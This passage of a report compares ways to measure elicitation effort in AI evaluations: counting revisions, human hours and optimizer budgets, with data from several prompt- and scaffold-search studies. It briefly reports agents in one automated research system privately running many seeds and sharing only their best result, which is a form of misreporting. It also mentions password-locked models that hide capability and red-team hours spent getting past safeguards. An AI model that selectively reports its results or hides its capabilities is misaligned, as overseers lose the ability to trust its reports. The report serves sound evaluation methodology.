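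The budgets match, however, only if an average KDLoop iteration uses as much of the budget as two ADAS iterations. ADAS and AFlow score each working candidate on a full set of 100 to 216 episodes, depending on the agent. A KDLoop experiment normally uses a subset of at least 30 episodes and moves to the full set only after a promising result. A KDLoop iteration could therefore use less of the budget than one ADAS iteration, or about three times as much.

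Zhou and colleagues also reported what each search used. The token counts below cover output from the models that ran the search, not from the models inside the robot agents.

| Agent | Method | Episodes | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT (navigation) | ADAS | 4,536 | 712,000 |
| | AFlow | 4,536 | 367,000 |
| | KDLoop | 3,042 | 1.2 million |
| SmartWay (navigation) | ADAS | 2,100 | 768,000 |
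| | AFlow | 2,000 | 292,000 |
| | KDLoop | 1,936 | 296,000 |
| ExploreEQA (answering questions) | ADAS | 2,100 | 1.0 million |
| | AFlow | 2,000 | 267,000 |
| | KDLoop | 1,628 | 507,000 |
| VoxPoser (moving objects) | ADAS | 4,200 | 481,000 |
| | AFlow | 4,000 | 244,000 |
| | KDLoop | 928 | 236,000 |

On the first three agents, KDLoop used 67%, 92% and 78% as many episodes as ADAS, so ten iterations were a reasonable but rough match in episodes. The VoxPoser search ended without a candidate after KDLoop reported a logging fault that the researchers had planted.

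Token counts match much less closely. On MapGPT, KDLoop used 1.7 times as many tokens as ADAS and more than three times as many as AFlow. ADAS and AFlow ran the same number of iterations and almost the same number of episodes, but ADAS used about two to four times as many tokens. One likely reason is that ADAS runs three separate agents for each proposal, while AFlow runs one.

It is also unclear how many changes KDLoop tested. The same paper's tally of attempted changes lists 9 for MapGPT, 11 for SmartWay and 10 for ExploreEQA, or about one per iteration. The tally may record only one change per iteration, but if it is complete, KDLoop's iterations took more episodes than those of ADAS mainly because it tested each change over more episodes, not because it tested more changes. Zhou and colleagues say their study does not rank the methods under matched compute, and these figures support that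 caution.

The study also shows that two searches with the same method and number of iterations can require very different amounts of work. A run of 100 episodes takes one to two hours, so Zhou and colleagues reduced AFlow's five validation passes to one. Their 20 AFlow iterations therefore used a fifth of the validation passes that 20 iterations would use at the recommended settings. Their software also discards an iteration if a stage fails and repairs don't fix it, so the iteration count leaves out some of the work on broken candidates.

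### Coding agents with no fixed loop

In all of these searches, an outer program controls when one iteration ends and the next begins. A coding agent can also search without an outer program. In Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, a single Claude Code session repeatedly edits a training script, measures the result, and keeps or discards the change.

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) adapted Autoresearch to other tasks and compared it with GEPA and the paper's own method. GEPA starts a new context for each candidate, so its proposals are easy to separate. Autoresearch works in one continuous context and chooses how many training examples to run. It could try an idea on two examples, edit the code, try five more, and then use the validation set. An observer might count that as one iteration or three. Borthwick and colleagues avoided the question by giving every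 method a budget of 1,500 evaluations.

An experiment with coding agents on a different kind of task shows how much the work in one session can vary. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Codex and Claude Code build statistical models of how people play a word game. Each of the 144 runs was a single execution of one agent, which explored the data, tried whatever models it chose, and submitted one script. The researchers varied the requested reasoning effort, among other settings.

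| Reasoning effort | Median number of models considered | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 3.2 |
| Default | 4 | 5.3 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6.5 |

The number of models also varied between runs at the same setting, and the paper's histograms group all counts of 15 or more together. Median token use, excluding cached text, rose from 29,400 at the lowest setting to 91,600 at the highest for Claude Code, and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. The most expensive run cost more than $33, while the median cost was $4.19 for Claude Code and an estimated $0.60 for Codex. Any of these searches could be reported as "one run" despite these differences. More effort did not reliably improve the score the agent was trying to optimize.

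The model counts come from the agents' own records, which may be incomplete. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes a system in which agents privately ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result, so a count based on their reports would have been too low.

### Possible definitions of an iteration

An evaluator could try to make iterations comparable by defining an iteration more strictly, as one code change, one session or one scored run (one pass of a candidate over a set of tasks).

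| Search | Code changes in one iteration | Scored runs in one iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search on ARC | 1 new agent, in up to 8 versions | 5 |
| AFlow, recommended settings | 1 edited workflow | 5 |
| AFlow, robot study | 1 edited agent | 1 |
| GRAFT | 2 new agents | 2 |
| ADIAS | 1 revision of up to 3 components | 1 on training tasks and 1 on validation tasks |
| KDLoop | Up to 3 | At least 1 per experiment |
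| Autoresearch | No fixed number | No fixed number |

A code change is the closest of these to a person's revision, but it is hard to say what counts as a change. Meta Agent Search may write eight versions of an agent and score only the last. Each new agent in GRAFT combines code from two parents, so the size of the change depends on which parent the evaluator compares it with. Some iterations change nothing. When Zhou and colleagues used ADAS on ExploreEQA, 10 of the 20 attempts were "no-change probes".

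Sessions are easy to count when the software opens a new one for each candidate. Sessions and candidates do not match one to one in Autoresearch, where the whole search is one session, or in the robot study, where a single ADAS proposal involves three agents with separate contexts. A careful definition does not solve this problem. Akhbari defines a run as one execution of a system, from receiving a task to returning a result. Under that definition, the automated researcher AIRA₂ spreads its search over many runs, because each worker submits one candidate and stops, while AI Scientist-v2, which writes research papers, explores a whole tree of alternatives within one run.

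Scored runs work better for most of these systems, because the software has to score a candidate before it can compare it with others. Akhbari makes the related point that in evolutionary searches, the risk of selecting a candidate with a misleadingly high score depends on the total number of evaluated attempts, not the number of generations. But a scored run can cover 20 puzzles or 216 robot episodes, and KDLoop can use a different set of episodes for each experiment. Running one candidate five times also takes as much scoring as running five candidates once each, but tests only one idea. In a continuous session, an agent may run part of a test, stop, and change the code, so a scored run has no clear boundary unless the evaluator's own software controls access to the tasks and logs every attempt.

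## The case for counting documented revisions and human hours

The best case for reporting documented revisions, and the hours behind them, is that other people can review the reasons for each change. A person who revises a configuration by hand usually has a particular failure in mind. If she writes that failure down, someone else can check whether she understood it correctly and whether the change helped. A log of scored runs without reasons doesn't allow this review, because it shows only that the software tried something.

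The hypothetical evaluator who made four revisions could also report her reasons for them: answers in the wrong format, runs that ended early, files the model never found, and answers it never checked. A reviewer could then compare that list with the 49 held-out tasks that the model got wrong. If 15 of them failed because the model could not open spreadsheets, a problem that none of the revisions addressed, the score of 51% is probably too low. If the model found the right file but reasoned badly in nearly all of them, another week of prompt edits would probably add less. Knowing that she used 250 metric calls would not help the reviewer tell these cases apart.

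She should also record the revision she dropped. A reviewer who suspects that the model needs better search can then see that she tested the idea once, with one tool, on 50 tasks. At AISI, researchers share negative as well as positive results, partly so that colleagues don't repeat experiments.

The reasons for revisions matter even more when an evaluator compares models. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so the evaluator may have to tune prompts separately to get each model's best performance. Readers then need to know whether both models got the same care. Reporting "ten revisions each" would be misleading if the evaluator spent all ten on formatting errors for one model and dealt with ten different problems for the other.

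The guidance below covers how to run an evaluation or write one up. It contains no argument that revisions or hours are the right unit, so the case for counting them is an inference from what evaluators are asked to do and record.

### METR's rule for when to stop

In March 2024, METR published example guidelines that include a procedure for reading a model's failures. The evaluator first gives the model basic fine-tuning, suitable tools and the best available scaffold, then reads the remaining failures on the development set and sorts them into three kinds.

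| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example | If it appears on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, with a fix that works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix, and no clear sign that the model could easily learn the skill | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
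| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for some tasks, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it if the evaluator has already worked on it during development |

The sorting can change the reported score. Suppose 6 of the evaluator's 49 held-out failures contain the right answer in the wrong format. METR would let her count those six as successes, which would raise her score from 51% to 57%. That gives her some discretion over the result, so the guidelines include a check against misuse in one direction. If removing or redoing runs significantly lowers the score, a reviewer should suspect that someone is trying to make the model look weak.

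The evaluator stops working on the development set when she has fixed or patched every spurious failure and has either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found that new types keep emerging.

This rule counts the causes of failure that have been dealt with, however many attempts each one took. An evaluator who fixes a formatting problem on the first try has dealt with one cause, and so has an evaluator who needs twelve tries. The same is true of a program that writes 200 prompts, if all of them adjust the answer format. Unlike a count of revisions, a count of causes therefore keeps its meaning when software does the revising.

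An evaluator can reach the rule's limit sooner by splitting "tool errors" into five causes instead of counting them as one. The rule also leaves open how hard she must try. For real failures, METR asks for a good-faith best effort during development, and a cause can count as addressed even if the effort fails. A list of causes does not show whether that effort took an afternoon or a month, which matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know if the failure marks the model's limit.

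METR also describes how a third party could review the work. The reviewer reads transcripts of the test runs, confirms that every failed run has a summary of what went wrong, and checks why the failure was still there. Acceptable explanations include that the failure never appeared on the development set, that the evaluators tried to fix it and could not, or that their fix did not carry over to the test tasks. The reviewer cannot confirm from test transcripts alone that someone tried a fix weeks earlier, so this review works only if the evaluators recorded their revisions and the reasons for them.

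As of 2024, METR had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It suggested trying the procedure on a reference model, or on a "password-locked" model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. Such a test could show whether dealing with five causes is enough to recover an ability the evaluators know is there.

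### What current guidance asks evaluators to record

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for more detailed records, though it has no stopping rule of this kind. Evaluators should document what changed in each iteration, why, and how the change affected results, whether a person or a language-model optimizer revised the prompt. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final configuration. The stated purpose is to let others judge whether the final setup tested the model fairly.

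The same rule applies to revisions of a scoring rubric, which are easy to overlook in a count. A score can rise because a better prompt helps the model or because a looser rubric accepts more answers. Each change is one iteration, but only the better prompt brings out more of what the model can do.

The Network doesn't define "iteration", so its rule is ambiguous for automated search. One step of OPRO can produce eight instructions. A single entry for the step would meet the letter of the rule, but if it described only the best instruction, it would leave out the other seven. One entry per candidate is the better reading because the rule is meant to let others judge the search, though it makes the log much longer.

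The guide also leaves open when evaluators should write down their reasons. An evaluator who has already seen the score may make up a reason that fits it. The Network describes preregistration, in which researchers settle their methods and objectives before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluations. An evaluator cannot preregister a response to failures she hasn't seen yet, but before rerunning the tasks she can write down what each revision should fix.

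The nearest American counterpart is NIST AI 800-2, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as an initial public draft with sections on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. NIST took comments until the end of March and does not appear to have published a final version since. The Network's guide, which builds on the draft, still linked to the January text in July. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in November, concerns a separately numbered draft and does not replace AI 800-2.

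The two documents overlap but differ in scope. The Network writes for third-party evaluators and refers them to the NIST draft for more detail on many points, including elicitation, which the draft calls performance optimization. The Network's guide excludes agentic evaluations, where a model uses tools over many steps, although the Network considers many of its practices applicable to them. The guide refers readers to AI 800-2 and other sources for questions about scaffold design. The Network's documentation rule therefore doesn't formally cover an evaluator who uses ADAS or GRAFT to search for scaffolds, even though such searches are harder for outsiders to follow than a prompt search.

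Neither document is binding. NIST calls its practices preliminary and voluntary, and it asked commenters which are established and which are only emerging. The Network leaves open which of its recommendations an evaluator with few resources should follow first. A full record of every iteration could be among the first things a small team drops.

### Researchers, weeks and person-hours

Counting hours has an advantage over counting revisions because it captures the difference between a one-minute typo fix and a week spent building a browser tool.

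The clearest example of effort stated in hours is in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which gives model text for each of its reporting criteria. The text on elicitation describes a core team of six full-time researchers who worked for eight weeks, 120 person-hours from outside specialists who developed adversarial prompts, and 40 hours of advice from domain experts. At 40 hours a week, the core team's share comes to

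6 researchers × 8 weeks × 40 hours = 1,920 person-hours.

However, the criterion does not require a report to state human hours. To receive any credit, a report must list the elicitation methods, including prompts, sampling strategies, tools and scaffolds. Full credit requires a detailed description of these methods, the process behind the prompts, and the limits on resources such as tokens or time per answer. The example texts often include more than the criterion requires, so a company could leave out the hours and still get full credit.

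*STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closer to requiring reports to state time spent in a neighboring criterion, which covers attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For full credit, a report must describe how rigorous those attempts were, and the standard gives time spent as an example of how to do so. In its sample text, an internal team spends 240 person-hours over six weeks developing techniques for use in all the evaluations. The team then finds that the model refuses many questions in one test and spends another 12 person-hours on that problem.

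The 12-hour figure is more informative than the 1,920-hour figure because it covers one cause of failure, refusals, in one test. A reader can ask whether 12 hours was enough to deal with them. The 1,920 hours cover every evaluation the company ran in-house. If there were ten, the average would be 192 hours each, but the team might have spent most of its time on two of them.

How much an hour of work achieves also depends on who does it. Someone who has tuned scaffolds for years may find in a day what a newcomer misses in a month. A team that reuses last year's scaffold may also spend only a few hours on a new model, although the scaffold took months to build. The two to three engineer-weeks that Starace reports for tuning scaffolds in METR's time-horizon study may leave out such earlier work.

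For some readers, labor is the right thing to measure. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to judge what different malicious actors could get from a model, given their skills and resources. If a dangerous result took a team of specialists 1,920 hours, fewer people could reproduce it than if it took one person an afternoon.

### When a program makes the revisions

The documentation rule is easy to follow for four revisions, but a medium GEPA run on the two-predictor example in DSPy's guide could produce from 15 to more than 270 rewrites, depending on how many it accepts. If a reviewer needed five minutes to compare each rewrite with the failures that prompted it, 15 rewrites would take 75 minutes and 270 would take 22.5 hours.

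The recorded reasons are also less reliable, because a model may have written them. The log might credit a rewrite with stopping the agent from quitting early when the gain came from a line about answer format in the same edit. People misdiagnose failures too, but the evaluator in the example ran each revision on 50 tasks, where she could see whether the early quitting had stopped. By default, GEPA tries a rewrite on three tasks before deciding whether to reject it. For a program that gets half of its tasks right, the standard error of a three-task score is about 29 percentage points. A log can include the effect of every rejected rewrite, as the Network asks, but most of those numbers would be too noisy to be informative.

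Some optimizers have no diagnosis to record. OPRO's optimizer works mainly from earlier instructions and their scores, so the only accurate reason for "Take a deep breath" would be that it followed a list of instructions that had scored well. MIPRO picks combinations of instructions and demonstrations because its statistical model rates them highly. An evaluator could have another model write a plausible reason for each candidate afterward, but this would add no evidence to the log.

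Counting hours is misleading in a different way, because hours can fall while the search grows. BudgetAPO can write 22 candidates with 250 metric calls. If a person needs half an hour to set it up, the reported hours would be far lower than for several days of manual revision, although the program tried more than five times as many new configurations. If the same person had first spent two weeks writing the search software, the reported hours would jump without any change in the search.

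A low figure can still be useful when considering attackers. If a configuration took half an hour of human time, skilled labor is not much of a barrier to reproducing it. But the report must then also state the computing cost, which may be the barrier instead.

### Reading a sample of the log

A defender of documented revisions can reply that nobody has to read all 270 rewrites. The evaluator's software can keep a lineage log, which records each candidate's parent configuration, what changed and the candidate's score. GEPA can already log rejected proposals as well as accepted ones. A reviewer could read every edit in the ancestry of the winning configuration, perhaps a dozen, and a random sample of the others.

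Sampling works well for judging how reliable the recorded reasons are overall. Suppose the reviewer reads 60 of the 270 rewrites, which takes five hours, and finds that all 60 reasons match the transcripts. By a standard rule of thumb, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, of the reasons are wrong. Sampling is much worse at finding a rare problem. If one rewrite copied an answer from the development set into the prompt, the sample would have a 22% chance of including it. Reading all the rewrites that led to the final configuration would catch the copied answer if it came from one of them, which is the case that matters most.

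Grouping the edits by the failure they address would make the record more like METR's count of causes. In an invented example, an optimizer raises a program's score from 40 to 62 on 100 validation tasks.

| Cause of failure | Failures at the start | Rewrites aimed at it | Failures at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer format | 18 | 140 | 2 |
| Stopped too early | 12 | 75 | 5 |
| Missed the relevant file | 16 | 52 | 15 |
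| Reasoned wrongly | 14 | 3 | 16 |
| **Total** | **60** | **270** | **38** |

A reader who saw only "270 rewrites" might take the 38 remaining failures as the model's limit. Judging by the table, that is probably true of the missed files, where 52 rewrites achieved almost nothing, but not of the reasoning errors, which are now the largest group and got three rewrites. Reasoning errors increased from 14 to 16 because some tasks that used to fail at an earlier stage now reach the reasoning stage. An evaluator who saw this table before finishing could direct the next part of the search at reasoning.

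At this scale, a model would probably have to sort the edits. The Network recommends that evaluators who use language models to scan transcripts check the results against human labels on a representative sample, and it suggests combining several scanners. The same precautions make sense for edit logs. Spurious failures should be the easiest to sort. METR expected that attentive people without domain expertise could recognize the ones that come from a model's habits, such as giving up early, and that GPT-4 could learn to do so. Telling a real failure from a tradeoff takes more judgment, because it depends on whether a fix would hurt performance on other tasks. The sorting model should come from a different family than the model that wrote the edits, because *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that automated graders can favor models from their own family.

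Some edits won't fit into one group. A long rewrite may respond to several failures at once, and a merge of two earlier candidates may respond to none. Recording the causes of each edit during the search would be easier than reconstructing them later. ADIAS already does something close to this by keeping a running list of issues. The evaluator's own software should write the log, because agents may report only their best results, as they did in the system that Akhbari describes.

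Publishing such a log may be impossible when the prompts contain jailbreaks or dangerous biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a company withhold such sensitive details from the public if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then attests to what it saw. An institute could do the sampling under the same arrangement and publish only the grouped table and its error rate.

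The reply therefore supports reviewing the revisions but not counting them. If the optimizer responds to failures, a grouped and sampled log can show which problems a search worked on, even if no person made the edits. The number of edits is still a poor measure of thoroughness, as the 140 rewrites on answer format illustrate. Hours remain useful if the evaluator divides them into setup, manual revision and review. A single total would not distinguish half an hour of setup and five hours of review from five and a half hours of manual revision.

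## The case for counting optimizer budget

An optimizer budget is a limit that an evaluator can set before a search and check afterward. Software can stop any search after 750 metric calls, 40 million tokens or $100, regardless of what the search counts as an iteration. GEPA may use six metric calls in one iteration and OPRO may use more than 2,000 in one step, but a limit on metric calls allows both the same amount of scoring.

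Giving two models the same search budget, set in advance, also makes uneven treatment much harder to hide. An evaluator who revises prompts by hand and wants one model to look strong can keep improving its prompt until the score is satisfactory, then spend a single afternoon on the other model. A fixed budget also lets another evaluator repeat the search, which nobody can do from a description like "three weeks of careful work".

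Counting optimizer budget has more explicit defenders than counting revisions or hours. But they wanted to compare methods fairly, and they do not argue for the further step of using a budget to judge how thoroughly someone elicited a model.

### The same limits for four methods

Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, asked whether several model calls answer a question better than one. Methods with several calls need several prompts, and researchers who write them by hand may spend the most time on the method that interests them. A higher score could then come from the method or from the extra work. To separate the two, Leins and colleagues fixed the structure of each method, used GEPA to improve the prompts, and gave every method the same maximum budget.

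They tested five methods:

- Task only: one call with no added instructions. GEPA did not optimize this baseline.
- Chain of thought: one call with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- Self-Refine: the model answers, criticizes its answer and revises it, for at most two rounds.
- Best-of-N: the model writes three independent answers, and a fourth call picks one.
- Debate: two copies of the model answer, each revises after reading the other's answer, and a judge writes the final one.

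The final tests used five open-weight models, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT-OSS, GLM and DeepSeek families. The tasks were 200 held-out problems from each of three benchmarks: Codeforces (programming), Lichess (chess puzzles) and AMC (high-school competition math).

For each benchmark, GEPA had 50 training tasks and 50 validation tasks. Each method could use at most 750 metric calls, based on a recommended 15 calls per training task. But 750 calls do not cost the same for every method, since one metric call in Debate runs the model five times. Leins and colleagues therefore added a second limit, on weighted tokens:

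weighted tokens = input tokens + 4 × (output tokens + reasoning tokens).

The 4 is their estimate of the ratio between what providers charge for a token the model writes and for one it reads. A call that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 10,000 counts as 42,000 weighted tokens. The limit was 40 million weighted tokens on Codeforces and 75 million on Lichess, enough for a full chain-of-thought search on each benchmark. Chain of thought could therefore use all 750 calls, while a method that used more tokens per call would reach the limit sooner.

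The number of rewrites in the table is calculated, not a published figure. The calculation assumes GEPA's default minibatch of three, subtracts 50 calls for the starting prompts and 50 for each accepted candidate, and divides the rest by six.

| | Chain of thought | Self-Refine | Best-of-N | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to improve | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model calls per metric call | 1 | 2 to 5 | 4 | 5 |
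| **Codeforces** | | | | |
| Metric calls used | 750 | 388 | 216 | 448 |
| Rewrites tried, at most | 66 | 23 | 11 | 33 |
| Candidates accepted | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Validation score, before and after | 20%, 82% | 48%, 76% | 52%, 74% | 80%, 80% |
| **Lichess** | | | | |
| Metric calls used | 750 | 264 | 254 | 204 |
| Rewrites tried, at most | 41 | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Candidates accepted | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
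| Validation score, before and after | 42%, 56% | 50%, 54% | 52%, 52% | 48%, 54% |

The three multi-call methods stopped well short of 750 calls, most likely because they reached the token limit. On Codeforces, Best-of-N got at most 11 rewrites for its three prompts, while chain of thought got up to 66 for its one prompt.

Leins and colleagues intended this outcome, describing their design as a common resource constraint that does not equalize iterations. Equalizing metric calls instead would have let Best-of-N use many more tokens. If the token limit did end its Codeforces search, each call used about 185,000 weighted tokens, so 750 calls would have used about 139 million, more than three times the limit.

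On the held-out tasks, averaged over the five models, Self-Refine scored 66.1% on Codeforces and Best-of-N 65.7%, compared with 61.5% for optimized chain of thought. On AMC, Best-of-N scored 90.5% and chain of thought 87.9%. No multi-call method did significantly better than chain of thought on Lichess. The multi-call methods used roughly two to four times as many tokens per answer as chain of thought.

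More tuning does not explain why Self-Refine and Best-of-N beat chain of thought on Codeforces, since they had no more tokens and made far fewer attempts. A reader could not establish this from the number of iterations alone, without the token budget.

The budget is less informative about the five models. GEPA ran once for each method on each benchmark, and in each run DeepSeek V4 Flash both answered the tasks and wrote the prompts. On Codeforces, the optimized chain-of-thought prompt scored 10 points above the task-only baseline with DeepSeek and 10.5 points below it with GLM, and the average difference was close to zero. DeepSeek also gained the most on Lichess, 8.5 points. The 40 million tokens therefore measure the effort spent on DeepSeek. The other four models got no search of their own, so an elicitation report that gave one budget for all five would be misleading.

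### The benchmark where the search found nothing

On AMC, GEPA did not improve on the starting prompts, which already scored close to the maximum. Leins and colleagues then wrote prompts by hand that did modestly better, and used those in the final tests. They say they made this exception to their protocol because they did not want AMC to have worse prompts than the other benchmarks.

The exception is reasonable, but the optimizer budget leaves it out. No limit on calls or tokens covers the time someone spent writing the AMC prompts. If Leins and colleagues had reported only the failed search, readers might also have concluded that nothing was left to find, although a person later found something.

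Across the five models, the handmade chain-of-thought prompt averaged 87.9%, 1.4 points below the task-only baseline, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. AMC is therefore weak evidence that people outperform optimizers, but it shows that an evaluator who combines automated search with manual work needs to report both.

### Matching an optimizer that sets its own budget

Applying the same limit to every method is harder when an optimizer has no simple setting for it. The number of metric calls in a MIPROv2 run, for example, depends on the size of the validation set, the number of modules in the program, and how many attempts it takes to collect enough successful examples.

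Agrawal and colleagues solved this by running MIPROv2 first. They recorded how many metric calls it used on each benchmark, from 2,270 on PUPA (a privacy task) to 6,926 on HoVer (a fact-checking task), and then limited GEPA to about the same number. They could not match the totals exactly because the two optimizers propose and validate candidates differently, but they report that the difference never exceeded 10.15%. GEPA's budgets for the model Qwen3 8B were 2,426 calls on PUPA and 7,051 on HoVer, about 7% and 2% above MIPROv2's.

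The two math benchmarks do not seem to fit both the range and the 10.15% figure. GEPA's budget on each was 1,839 calls, 19% below the smallest MIPROv2 total in the paper, so either the range or the figure probably leaves them out. If so, GEPA had the smaller budget on those benchmarks.

Matching the number of metric calls also roughly matched the cost. In the GPT-4.1 mini experiments, GEPA cost $86, 13% more than MIPROv2 at $76, although these totals may include the final tests as well as the searches. With merging turned on, GEPA cost $67.

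An evaluator could use the same procedure to compare an older in-house tool with a newer optimizer. The procedure only requires software that logs every metric call.

### Candidates, metric calls, tokens and money

Evaluators can state a budget in several units, and different changes to the search affect the count in each. For example, a search might try 20 candidates and score each on every validation task.

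| Change to the search | Candidates | Metric calls | Tokens | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many validation tasks | Same | Double | About double | About double |
| A scaffold that calls the model five times instead of once | Same | Same | About five times | About five times |
| A prompt-writing model with higher prices | Same | Same | Similar | Higher |
| The provider halves its prices | Same | Same | Same | Half |

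The number of candidates most closely tracks how many chances a search has to find something better. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found some evidence that these chances matter in optimizers where a model criticizes answers and then rewrites the prompt. In one experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved logic puzzles about who is lying. At each step, the optimizer wrote between one and five variants of the prompt, scored them on 50 validation puzzles, and adopted the best if it beat the current prompt.

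Searches with five variants per step did significantly better than searches that adopted every new prompt untested. Searches with one variant per step did not, even though they could also reject a bad prompt. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from having more prompts to choose from. The paper's standard search has ten steps, so readers given only the number of steps could not tell whether a search tried 10 variants or 50.

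The evidence is limited, however. The correlation between the number of variants and the score was weak (a Kendall's tau of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), and it comes from one task and one model, which Melcer and colleagues chose because validation had helped unusually much there. Testing five variants per step instead of one also raises the number of validation calls over ten steps from about 500 to about 2,500, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more candidates from the effect of more metric calls. In another experiment, searches that ran for 100 steps had about the same accuracy on their training tasks at the end as after ten steps, so more candidates do not always help.

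Metric calls are comparable between optimizers but normally exclude calls to the model that writes the prompts. Liu and colleagues, for example, don't count these calls for any of the methods they compare.

*P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between training a model by reinforcement learning and using GEPA to find prompts for the problems that the model still fails. In each epoch (one pass through the training problems), GEPA may use at most 10,000 rollouts. According to the paper, this limit covers all calls to the model that writes the prompts, as well as the minibatches and the evaluations on development problems.

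With 5,000 training problems and six attempts at each, the full budget for an epoch is

5,000 × 6 + 10,000 = 40,000 rollouts.

Lu and colleagues compared P²O with ordinary training at eight attempts per problem because that also takes 40,000 rollouts an epoch. With the model Qwen3-4B and one of their training sets, P²O averaged 63.0% on six math benchmarks and ordinary training averaged 54.9%. Increasing ordinary training to twelve attempts per problem, or 60,000 rollouts an epoch, gave 54.7%, so extra rollouts alone do not explain P²O's advantage.

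The accounting has two weak points. First, the paper's pseudocode subtracts evaluations from the budget but not prompt-writing calls, so it's unclear whether the software enforced the limit as described. The effect would probably be small, because each rewrite comes with two minibatch evaluations. Second, a combined total gives every call the same weight. In one version of P²O, the prompt writer was Kimi-K2, a much stronger model than the one in training, and a call to it could cost far more than an ordinary rollout. Lu and colleagues report Kimi-K2's tokens separately, at under 500,000 in total. Evaluators could likewise report one total for all calls and a separate figure for the prompt writer.

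A search can also use much less than its limit. With a limit of 100 calls, BudgetAPO may stop after 79 because another pass would not fit. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 250 calls in their main comparison and reran any search that used fewer than 200, except those of one optimizer that leaves part of its budget unused by design. They had no such rule when they tested a wider range of budgets on one model, and the published averages for that test include three BudgetAPO searches with limits of 500 or 1,000 calls that stopped after 192, 266 and 709.

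A token count reflects the length of prompts and answers, and it includes the work of writing prompts if the evaluator logs both the optimizer and the model being tested. But a plain total is misleading because output tokens cost more than input tokens. Melcer and colleagues used 3.58 billion input tokens and 2.12 billion output tokens. At $3 per million for input and $15 per million for output, they put the cost at $42,537. Output accounted for 37% of the tokens and 75% of the cost.

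Weighting corrects for this if the weight matches the prices, which here means a weight of 5. Multiplying the weighted total by the input price would then give the full cost. A weight of 4, as in the study of multi-call methods, would give $36,179, which is 15% too low but accurate enough for most comparisons. Adding up tokens from different models is a larger problem, because one model's tokens may cost many times as much as another's and models divide the same text into tokens differently.

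A dollar figure can combine calls to different models, and people outside the field understand it. But it is also the unit most affected by things unrelated to the search. Leins and colleagues ran most of their models on their own hardware and reported tokens because prices vary between providers. Melcer and colleagues shared an account with other users, so they could only estimate their costs from list prices.

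Dollar budgets also become outdated quickly, because prices change and newer models often reach the same score for less. If the cost of reaching a given score fell tenfold in a year, a $1,000 search would cost about $100 a year later, so equal dollar budgets in two reports could represent very different amounts of work.

Such a fall in cost would not affect every part of a search equally, since some of it would come from people switching to cheaper models. An evaluator who has to test a particular model cannot replace it, and its price may hardly change. But she can choose a cheaper model to write the prompts, so that part of the bill is likely to fall faster. A dollar figure is therefore much more useful when reported with the date, the models, their prices and the token counts.

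Whatever the unit, a budget usually covers only the search that the evaluator chose to report. Melcer and colleagues estimate that their preliminary experiments used about as many tokens as the experiments in their paper. If an evaluator abandons three searches and reports the fourth, the stated budget could be about a quarter of what she used. The earlier searches, if run on the same tasks, also give her more chances to pick a lucky result.

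### Equal budgets can buy unequal searches

The main objection to counting budgets is that the same budget can produce a thorough search with one optimizer and almost no search with another. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GEPA needed 500 metric calls on the model GPT-OSS-20B to reach an average of 65.1% over seven benchmarks, about the same as the 64.9% BudgetAPO reached with 100 calls.

GEPA scored 59.2% with a budget of 100 calls and 60.0% with 300, then jumped to 64.3% with 350. On five of the seven benchmarks, GEPA had to score the starting prompt on 300 validation tasks before it could try anything else, and 350 was the first budget Liu and colleagues tested that left room for a search. The jump came at 350 largely because of the validation-set size they chose. A smaller set would have let GEPA start searching sooner, so the fivefold difference is not a fixed property of the two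 optimizers.

On Gemma-4-31B, the main model in the study, 15 of 21 GEPA runs (71%) with 250 calls returned the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did.

With the same budget, the same optimizer can find better or worse prompts depending on which model writes them. Lu and colleagues compared two prompt writers in GEPA's first search, when the model in training and its unsolved problems were still the same for both. The solve rate on the development problems was 31.7% with the best prompt from Kimi-K2 and 26.7% with the best prompt from the original version of the model in training. Both searches were limited to 10,000 rollouts.

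*Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2026) tested the objection on a much larger scale. It ran 20 optimizers on 106 software-engineering tasks, such as choosing settings for a database, with four budgets and 20 repetitions. The budgets were small because scoring one setting can require building and testing a whole program. On half of the tasks, the best optimizer with 30 evaluations was different from the best with 200. On 58%, the best optimizer changed at least once across the four budgets.

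Some of these changes could be chance, since several of the 20 optimizers may perform almost equally well. But when Ganguly and Menzies grouped optimizers whose scores were statistically hard to tell apart, the best optimizer for one budget still fell outside the top group for another on up to half of the tasks.

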